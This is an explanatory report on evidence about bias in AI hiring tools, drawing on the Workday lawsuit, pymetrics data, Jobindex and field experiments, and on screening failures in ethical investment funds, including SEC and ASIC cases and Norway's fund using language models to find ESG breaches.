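Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a tool's unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. At this stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin counted Amazon's abandoned tool, which Mobley's complaint cited, among the reasons to think that Workday's software might have caused the rejections.

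She also reasoned that because Workday was the common factor in all the rejections, they resembled 100 qualified applicants like Mobley being rejected by a single employer. But Mobley was also a common factor, and if employers disliked something else in his work history, they would have rejected him just as consistently. His applications don't include a comparison like the iTutorGroup applicant's, in which only the date of birth changed.

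Long runs of rejections also happen by chance. At the large company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. If an applicant had an independent 5% chance of passing that stage each time, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 170. Among a million such applicants, about 6,000 would be rejected all 100 times, and people with long runs of rejections are presumably the most likely to sue.

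### What Workday's features do

The lawsuit now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

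On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the court to treat the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, and Workday disputes this, according to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

An earlier version of the complaint made a similar allegation about pymetrics, the vendor whose assessment games were trained on data from clients' current employees. Workday's lawyers told the court in 2025 that the feature in question, Workday Assessment Connector, only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

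Label bias is an obvious risk if the plaintiffs are right. But if Candidate Skills Match only compares lists of skills, as Workday describes it, it may not use any hiring labels that could be biased. Older applicants could still score lower if they described the same skills in older terms, but the plaintiffs would have to show that this happens.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim if they were 40 or over and had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Unlike most class actions, this kind of collective action includes only people who choose to join.

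Members must also have been "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, did not recommend hiring the applicant, and either sent the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. She left the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" rating counts as a recommendation.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that employers can turn its AI features off, and that some plaintiffs had received interviews or job offers through its platform. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She thought evidence about the whole group could answer whether the AI disadvantages people over 40.

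Mobley had to make substantial allegations but did not have to prove them, so the ruling was not a finding of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this standard a "low bar". In July 2025 the court added people whom HiredScore's features had assessed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but the court left that question for later.

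Workday has also challenged the age claim, arguing that the federal age-discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country support this view. Judge Lin disagreed in 2024, but a higher court could overrule her.

Three more named plaintiffs have since joined Mobley, and the case now includes claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California's law can protect people who live elsewhere and apply for jobs in other states or countries. She based this on the allegation that Workday took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

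In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software can detect signs of illness. The complaint's examples include medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday told Insurance Journal that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits. Such technology could still rely on proxies for those traits, since a gap in employment history can reflect an illness the application never mentions. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

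On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the class action and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each employer switches on and configures the software's features. It also says that for the overwhelming majority of people in the age collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI assessed them. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

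### Evidence that the plaintiffs can't get

The obvious test would be to compare how the software rates older and younger applicants for similar jobs. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the lawsuit don't include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often be used in place of age, but this requires access to the applications.

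Two rulings of 29 May 2026 made such evidence harder to get. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday disclose the results of its own bias tests or its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the test data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet. She also found that Workday had no right to demand the applicant data from its customers, some of whom had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

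A company can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret in court. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise employers that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing. An employer that follows this advice may learn about a problem sooner, but outsiders may have more difficulty finding out about it.

Beeler ordered Workday to produce its reports on the race and sex of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports could show that Workday knew of a disparity, but not what caused it. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring reports of this kind.

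In its November filings, Workday says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This would be strong evidence if it compared selection rates, but accounts from rejected applicants don't include the data needed to calculate them.

Suppose that 10% of younger applicants advance whether or not the employer uses the feature, while 8% of older applicants advance without it and 6% with it. The feature lowers the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.6 and keeps a quarter of the older applicants who would otherwise have advanced from doing so. Yet the plaintiffs' accounts would sound almost identical, because 92% of older applicants would report failure without the feature and 94% with it.

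### Why so few cases surface

Numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Insurance Journal, but there have been few lawsuits. Experts suggest applicants often don't know when an employer uses such software, and that suing over new technology is complicated. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, made the point about applicants not knowing to Dastin in 2018.

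Two job seekers sued another vendor, Eightfold, in California in January 2026 over this secrecy. They argue that its scores of applicants are a kind of consumer report, like a credit report. If a court agrees, applicants could gain the right to see such reports and dispute errors in them. The plaintiffs don't need to prove that the scores disadvantage any group. Eightfold denies their allegations.

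The known cases came to light in different ways. Insiders spoke to a reporter about Amazon, LinkedIn checked its own rankings for a problem, and an applicant to iTutorGroup reapplied with a different date of birth. Such cases can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happens. At LinkedIn, for example, men were readier to apply for jobs. How common such failures are remains unknown, because nobody knows how many similar systems failed unnoticed or passed careful tests whose results were never published. Lawsuits aren't a representative sample either, because a vendor with thousands of customers will disappoint more applicants than a small one, whether or not its software is fair.

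## Reported cases in investment products

Investment funds provide better evidence than recruiting software because outsiders can compare what a fund told investors it would avoid with what it later disclosed buying. Most of the failures below happened because the list of forbidden companies was incomplete or nobody checked it.

### WisdomTree's incomplete lists

In March 2020 the American asset manager WisdomTree turned three of its exchange-traded funds, worth about $138 million in all, into ESG funds. The prospectuses said that the funds excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures", but the funds held both kinds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, made WisdomTree pay $4 million. WisdomTree accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024), without admitting or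 denying the findings.

A computer model chose the shares based on good ESG scores and signs of good future returns. It was also supposed to exclude every company in the forbidden industries, but it could exclude only those on a list that WisdomTree built from data it bought.

WisdomTree's main vendor sold five data sets on fossil fuels. WisdomTree bought the ones on thermal coal, oil sands and Arctic drilling, but not the ones on shale or on the oil and gas industry in general. Shortly before the launch, it noticed that some fossil-fuel companies were missing from the data, so it added a second vendor's data, which sorted companies by their main business. But it excluded only the "energy" sector, and the second vendor classed companies that pipe gas to homes as utilities. The funds ended up holding several gas distributors, as well as a freight railway that carried coal, fracking sand and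 crude oil.

If the main vendor had no research on a company, the model treated the company as acceptable unless the second vendor's energy list included it. Excluding unresearched companies by default would have made the funds somewhat less diversified, especially in emerging markets if the vendor covered few companies there.

The vendor that supplied the tobacco list had told WisdomTree that it did not count a retailer's tobacco sales if they made up less than 10% of revenue, which would exempt most supermarkets. By the launch, the vendor was trying to include retailers below that threshold but still missed some. In June 2020 it added manual checks, and at the next quarterly rebalancing, 11 weeks later, WisdomTree's model marked 35 of the funds' holdings for sale. Better data had fixed most of the omissions without any change to the model. However, WisdomTree also kept investing in some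 companies that the vendor had identified as tobacco sellers, including, according to the SEC, a large internet retailer.

By September 2020, WisdomTree's own reports showed that the funds held fossil-fuel companies. The SEC found that the funds' board received only one page of such a report, headed "Sample Report", and that later versions counted only thermal coal. WisdomTree had no written procedure for excluding companies. After an SEC examination, it rewrote the prospectuses in November 2022 to define fossil-fuel activities as Arctic oil and gas, oil sands and thermal coal, the three activities covered by the data sets it had originally bought. The funds continued to hold gas distributors until the funds closed in February 2024.

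### A Shari'ah adviser with no written checks

Wahed Invest is a robo-adviser (a service that invests clients' money automatically) that markets itself as following Islamic law. It advertised that it excluded companies that earn money from alcohol, pork, weapons, gambling, adult entertainment or interest, and those with too much debt. Until July 2019, it invested clients' stock-market money in shares from two Shari'ah indices it did not control, and an outside firm periodically checked the choices.

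The SEC's order *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) found that Wahed had no written procedure for keeping portfolios compliant over time. Wahed also had no written procedure for "purification", which means working out how much of a client's income came from forbidden activities so that the client can give it to charity, but it still sent each client an annual purification report. The order does not identify any forbidden company that clients owned.

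Wahed also told clients that it periodically rebalanced their portfolios, but it didn't do so between September 2018 and July 2019. This could matter for ethics as well as risk, because a company that passes the debt test one year can borrow heavily and fail it the next, and a portfolio that nobody rebalances will keep the company's shares.

Wahed also advertised funds that did not exist, and it used more than $13 million of clients' money to start its own fund without first telling them about its conflict of interest. It agreed to pay $300,000 and hire an independent compliance consultant, according to MFDF's *Robo-Adviser Sanctioned for Compliance Failures, Non-Adherence to Investment Process* (2022).

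### Errors inherited from an index

Many ethical funds copy an index that another company maintains, so they also copy its mistakes. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Admits Erroneous Stock Holdings in 2 ESG ETFs* (2019) reported that from 21 June to 5 August 2019, two Vanguard ESG funds held stocks they should have avoided, because of the way the index provider FTSE Russell had screened companies. The 11 mistaken holdings in the American fund included a gun maker and a private prison operator.

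Vanguard's gun-free ETF held 219 shares of a gun maker, worth about $9,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard put shares of gun maker in a gun-free ETF* (2019). That was only about $1.60 for every $100,000 invested in the $578 million fund. The error still alarmed other fund managers, who met to check their own controls, and FTSE Russell agreed to justify all future additions to its ESG indices, according to Bloomberg's *Vanguard Social-Investing Error Prompts Funds to Check Controls* (2019).

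A larger case concerned an "ethically conscious" bond fund run by Vanguard's Australian company. Bloomberg had designed the fund's index at Vanguard's request. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the judge imposed a penalty of A$12.9 million and listed three gaps in the screening:

- It covered only companies, and generally only those listed on a stock exchange.
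- If several companies shared a stock-exchange ticker, the researchers examined only the one with the most debt and applied the result to the rest.
- From July 2020 the fossil-fuel screen omitted companies that earned money from transporting or exploring for thermal coal.

Because of the second gap, a coal-mining subsidiary could pass if a larger sister company met the fund's rules. The fund held at least 23 bonds from 12 issuers that broke its rules, including those on fossil fuels and alcohol.

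The judge also found that about 74% of the fund by value was unscreened, according to ASIC (2024), the Australian regulator that brought the case. Global bond indices consist largely of government debt, which a screen for companies does not cover, so the unscreened holdings were not necessarily unethical. The judge accepted Vanguard's argument that its product documents and website had promised to screen only companies, but Vanguard's other publicity had promised to screen everything.

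### Rules that failed, and a product with little automation

None of these cases involved machine learning. WisdomTree's model applied vendors' lists, Wahed bought shares from existing indices, and Vanguard's funds followed rules written by people. The cases show how an automated rule can fail when its data are incomplete, but not how a system behaves when it learns to maximise returns.

Inspire Investing, an American firm, sold "biblically responsible" funds that excluded companies with "any degree of participation" in activities such as gambling, abortion or LGBT promotion. It said that software and data science produced its scores, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Inspire Investing, LLC* (2024) found that a small staff did the research by hand, mainly by looking for company names on the donor and sponsor lists of well-known organisations. The staff excluded some companies for donations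 that other companies in the funds had also made. Inspire paid $300,000.

The SEC's order against WisdomTree doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether its model, which selected companies that showed signs of high returns, favoured fossil-fuel companies. If the model bought 20% of all the companies it could choose from but 40% of the fossil-fuel companies that the incomplete list had failed to exclude, that would suggest that the search for returns favoured them. If it bought 20% of both, the incomplete list alone would explain the fossil-fuel purchases. The SEC didn't need these figures to show that WisdomTree had broken its promise.

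These cases therefore do not support the concern that a learned objective will steer clients into tobacco or arms investments. That concern rests on mathematical arguments, past market data and experiments.

### Using language models to find ethical problems

AI can also help investors find misconduct. TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses Anthropic's Claude for this. The fund is worth about $2.2 trillion and owns shares in around 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*.

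Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* describes how the fund it manages screens new companies. On the day a company enters the share portfolio, a language model scans public information about it. If the model finds signs of a problem, it searches further and writes a summary. Staff learn of possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours of the purchase. A person always reviews the information before the fund acts.

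Norges Bank Investment Management says that in "multiple instances" it sold such companies before the wider market reacted. It finds the tools most useful for small companies in emerging markets, where data vendors may have little coverage and only local-language media may report a scandal. WisdomTree's model let companies through when its vendor had no research on them, so a similar search might have caught some of its mistakes.

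The fund itself reported these successes. To judge the tools, an outsider would also need to know how many companies they flagged wrongly and how many problems they missed. Suppose that 1% of 7,200 companies have a serious problem, and that a model flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It would flag about 65 companies correctly and 356 wrongly, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. If the fund sold its holdings in every flagged company without human review, it would drop hundreds of companies that had no serious problem.

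The tools also serve the fund's mandate to earn the highest possible return at acceptable risk. The fund sells its holdings in these companies because it expects their conduct to cost shareholders money, so it has no such reason to sell when harmful conduct is profitable and unlikely to be punished.

The fund has handled ethical exclusions separately, and their effect on its returns depends on the reason for exclusion. Since 2006, excluding companies for their conduct has raised the cumulative return of its share index by about 1.1 percentage points, mostly through exclusions for severe environmental damage, while excluding companies for their products has lowered it by about 3.5 points, mainly because of weapons and, to a lesser extent, tobacco. These figures are not adjusted for risk and cover a single period. Still, a model trained only on this record to maximise returns could learn to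 avoid the worst polluters and buy arms makers.

### What an adviser owes a silent client

In the American and Australian cases, the authorities punished firms for breaking their promises, not for owning tobacco or coal. The Investment Adviser Association's *SEC Fines Adviser for Misleading Clients on Faith-Based Investment Strategy* (2022) describes the SEC's standard as "say what you do and do what you say". If WisdomTree had promised nothing about tobacco, it could have held shares in the same shops without misleading anyone.

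Some people think this is right because an adviser's duty is to earn a return unless the client asks for something else. They argue that clients disagree about which industries are wrong, so an adviser who avoided arms makers without being asked would be investing other people's money according to personal morals. A client who objects to tobacco can say so, or can take the higher return and give it to a cancer charity. They add that returns are easier to check than ethics, and that advisers could use ethics to excuse poor results.

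Arguably, "unless the client says otherwise" is a fair rule only if the adviser asks, and many clients have never been asked. Wahed matched its clients to portfolios by the risk tolerance they stated. A robo-adviser that asks about nothing else and makes no ethical promise has no data showing that a client might not want tobacco shares because their father died of lung cancer. Its optimiser treats the missing answer as no preference, much as WisdomTree's model treated missing research as approval. In August 2022, the European Union began requiring investment advisers to ask clients about their sustainability preferences.

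The reply is persuasive because asking clients takes little effort, but their answers may depend on whether the question includes a price. The Norwegian fund estimates that its ethical exclusions have reduced the return on its share index by 0.03 percentage points a year. Someone who invested $10,000 at 7% for 20 years would end up with about $220 less than the $38,700 they would otherwise have. A reduction ten times as large would cost them about $2,100, and some clients who accepted the first price would refuse the second. An adviser who asks only "Do you want to invest ethically?" doesn't learn what price a client would accept or which industries the client objects to.

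A client's wishes can also change. The Norwegian fund belongs to the country's people, and their parliament decides how much ethics should count in its investments. In November 2025, interim guidelines stopped Norges Bank from making new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The fund could still sell its shares in a company over forced labour if it saw a financial risk.

In its October 2026 report, the committee proposed allowing investment in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and letting economic considerations override ethical ones, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026). The nuclear proposal drew furious criticism the same day, News in English reported in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The interim guidelines will stay in force until parliament decides, according to the fund's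 Council on Ethics.

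## Records and field experiments from recruiting systems in use

Most lawsuits and news stories about hiring software begin when someone notices a problem and speaks up. The records of a system in use also cover applicants who never suspected anything, so they can show how common a problem is. In field experiments, researchers randomly assign real applicants to different hiring procedures, which can show what caused the problem. Both kinds of evidence are rare because a company has to share its records or change how it hires.

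### Four million applications judged on games

pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on how they play assessment games, did open its files. The researchers behind *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* obtained its scores for 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

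Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Each client's model then scored them on how closely their play matched that of employees the client had picked as examples. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend" and the rest a "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. A position drew about 2,400 applications, so applicants who weren't recommended probably had little chance of a human reading theirs.

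Such a model could reproduce an employer's past preferences. But the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. Its own earlier analysis, which pooled all applications, found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. The independent researchers got the same result when they pooled the data, and a different one when they tested each position separately:

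| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact here only if the gap is also statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged, or about 4 of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants.

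Pooling results across positions can hide a disparity at one of them. In an invented example, two positions each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. At the first, the model recommends 60% of White and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. At the second, it recommends 50% of White and 58% of Black applicants. The pooled rates are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 0.91, so the vendor passes. But the higher rate at the second position doesn't help Black applicants for the first, and US guidelines assess each job separately.

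The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the failures, because the ratios for Black and Asian applicants then fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

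About 60% of applicants gave no race, and the researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had given theirs, so they expect they missed some adverse impact. They had no data on job performance, so they could not check whether the games predicted good work, which an employer would need to show to defend a model that has adverse impact. They also do not know how each employer used the recommendations.

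Pooled results can also hide gaps when people do part of the work. At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but in mid-salary jobs women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.79. The gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The audit can't determine how much of it came from the software, because the analysts chose their own search terms and TalentClue keeps its matching method secret.

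The Barcelona records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio can't detect this absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

### Rejected by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, they may all reject the same person for the same reason. The vendor pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Someone who applied within that period to two companies that shared a model was in effect assessed only once.

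Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were not. If each application had independently carried the average 42% chance of failing, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* makes a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and still finds more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

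Part of the excess could come from who keeps applying. People who have failed nine times have more reason to apply a tenth time than people who already have a job, so the most persistent applicants may be weaker than average. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with results got at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because these people would have to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

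Ability might explain more of the pattern, because separate employers would also tend to agree about applicants who really are better suited to most jobs. The researchers compared the pymetrics records with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection was about as common there as chance predicts, but Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to judge. The pymetrics records show that the same applicants tended to be rejected by multiple employers, but not how much of this came from the shared vendor and how much from the applicants themselves.

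### Recruiters with an optional AI list

The pymetrics data don't show what human recruiters would have done with the same applicants, but Jobindex, a Danish job portal, offers a comparison. Its recruiters find candidates for employers by searching more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photos and gender hidden. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of 100 recommended people for each vacancy, which they can open or skip to search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

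They divided the share of women with available CVs whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men:

| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Women's contact rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| AI alone (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who opened the AI list | 37,070 | 0.85 |

The AI-only figure assumes that Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top picks for each vacancy, and as many of them as recruiters actually did. When recruiters opened the list, the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, and the people they then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest selection, and suggest that seeing the list improved the later searches.

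But the recruiters chose whether to open the list for each vacancy, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. If they skipped it more often for construction jobs, where most candidates are men, the ratio without AI would be lower even if the list had no effect.

The study's figures suggest that this happened. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters opened the list and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The same software made both sets of picks, so the difference of roughly 0.03 must come from the vacancies or the available candidates. Recruiters with AI had an advantage of only 0.04 over recruiters without it, so most of that advantage may reflect which vacancies they used it for. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random half of its vacancies.

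The comparison between recruiters and AI alone is stronger, because both can be compared on the same vacancies. Where recruiters skipped the list, their choices had a ratio of 0.81, while the AI's choices would have had a ratio of about 0.68. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to recruiters' suggestions, so it may also have learned who tends to reply, as LinkedIn's ranking did.

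The calculation counts every available CV, whether or not the person could do the job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination. Kaya and Bogers also compared people within the same job category, which only partly accounts for qualifications. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of the 87 categories, including nursing and midwifery (0.87), but at a higher rate for executive and board positions (1.39). More balanced selections got very slightly more positive replies, so balance doesn't seem to have made the suggestions less relevant. The study doesn't cover hiring, because Jobindex rarely learns whom employers choose.

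### Who sees the job advert

Software can narrow the pool of applicants by controlling who sees a job advert. In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an online advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They set it to reach men and women alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap.

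They found that price explained the result. Advertising platforms auction each view, and shops and consumer brands bid heavily to reach younger women, which raises the price of women's views. A system that seeks the most views for a given budget therefore buys more views from men. Suppose 1,500 men's views are available at 4 cents each, and women's views cost 5 cents. With $100, the system buys all 1,500 men's views for $60 and spends the remaining $40 on 800 women's views, so men make up 65% of the audience even if nobody involved prefers male scientists. The employer could buy a separate campaign for women, but targeting a job advert by sex may break discrimination law.

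Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an advert's content also affects who sees it. They ran job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85% female. Facebook was predicting who would find each advert relevant. Adverts with larger budgets also reached a higher share of women, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

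In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why men and women are shown different job ads. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications, such as delivery driving for a company with mostly male drivers and for one with mostly female drivers. On Facebook, the audience for each ad skewed towards the gender that already made up most of the company's workforce in that job. They did not find the same skew on LinkedIn.

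In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex, and France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither decision is legally binding. An audit of the employer's screening software would miss this discrimination, because people who never saw the advert don't appear among the applicants.

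### The same interviews, scored by AI and by recruiters

Field experiments avoid Jobindex's main weakness because recruiters do not choose the procedure. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. One group only had to confirm their interest, and 85% did. A small second group was invited to a live video interview, and 68% took part. The largest group had to record answers to five questions without an interviewer, and 40% did so.

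The recorded interview put off women slightly more than men. Women completed it 5 percentage points less often than men, whereas in the group without an interview, women and men confirmed their interest at about the same rate. Telling applicants that AI would assess their answers made little difference, so the recording itself seems to have been the main deterrent. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected more competition in them.

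Avery and colleagues then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each score the same 1,019 recorded interviews, with the AI reading only the transcripts. The AI gave women and under-represented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher scores than the recruiters did. Women made up 52% of the AI's top-scoring quarter and 37% of the recruiters', while minority applicants made up 37% of the AI's and 30% of the recruiters'.

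The recorded interview therefore reduced women's share of the candidates, while the AI's scoring raised it. Women were about 45% of the people who continued when there was no interview, 41% of those who completed a recorded one and 52% of the AI's shortlist. An employer that used recorded interviews but kept human assessors would have deterred women without the AI's higher scores to offset this.

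A shortlist with more women can also have an adverse impact on men. Men's impact ratio is about 0.64 in the AI's top quarter, below the four-fifths threshold, while women's ratio in the recruiters' top quarter is about 0.85, which passes. These figures pool three jobs, so the ratios for each job could differ. Avery and colleagues also report a larger gap between the two methods' top 10%, but the recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top 10% and top 25% were the same people.

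Whether the AI corrected a bias or introduced one depends on which applicants would have done the job better. Avery and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. This favours the AI, but its score explained only 2% of the variation, and the difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant. Getting a job is also an imperfect sign of ability. More than half of Fortune 100 companies use the interview platform, so some of the later employers may have relied on the same AI, which would make its scores look more accurate than they are.

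### When AI conducts the interview

In another experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and a standardised test, and made the decisions.

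Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. More of them also started work and stayed through the first weeks. Among the hires with performance records, performance did not differ significantly between those the AI interviewed and the others. The higher offer rate alone does not show whether hiring became more diverse, because if offers rise by 12% for every demographic group, the impact ratios stay the same.

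*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters would see the interview report or only the résumé and its automated score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

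The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one type of job. Of 35 finalists selected with AI assistance, 19 passed, compared with 12 of 35 selected the ordinary way. This difference could easily be luck, since reshuffling the finalists at random would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

The AI scores favoured younger and less experienced applicants than the résumé scores did. Aka and colleagues compared each applicant's rank under the two scores. The third who gained most from the AI scores were 24 years old on average and had 2.7 years of experience, while the third who gained least were 27 and had 5.6 years. Replacing credentials with a test of skills could plausibly produce this result, especially since 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that they couldn't demonstrate. These applicants are too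 young for the result to be more than limited evidence about the over-40s in the Workday lawsuit, but an employer using such interviews would have reason to check its results by age.

The interview also moved work from recruiters to applicants. It took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of those invited did not complete it. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour it saved recruiters. People with little free time may be the first to drop out. In this case, the dropout rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

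### Why AI raised diversity in one place and lowered it in another

In Avery and colleagues' study, an AI interview tool increased the share of women and minority applicants on shortlists. At Jobindex, the software alone would have chosen fewer women than recruiters did, and at some employers pymetrics' models recommended far fewer Black applicants than White ones. These results probably differ in part because the systems learned from different data. pymetrics used data on people whom employers had already hired, and Jobindex used replies from people whom recruiters had already contacted, so past choices could influence both. The interview tool learned from experts' ratings of specific skills, such as communication, in over 125,000 interviews. The experts may have been prejudiced, but their ratings did not depend on whom a particular company had hired before.

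The recruiters in the two studies also had different information about applicants. Avery and colleagues' recruiters heard or saw the applicants, while the AI read only their words. At Jobindex, recruiters couldn't see names, photos or gender, which probably made their choices harder to improve on. This suggests that AI may raise diversity most where it replaces people who can see or hear which group an applicant belongs to. But the two studies also differ in country, occupation and stage of hiring, so comparing them can't establish this.

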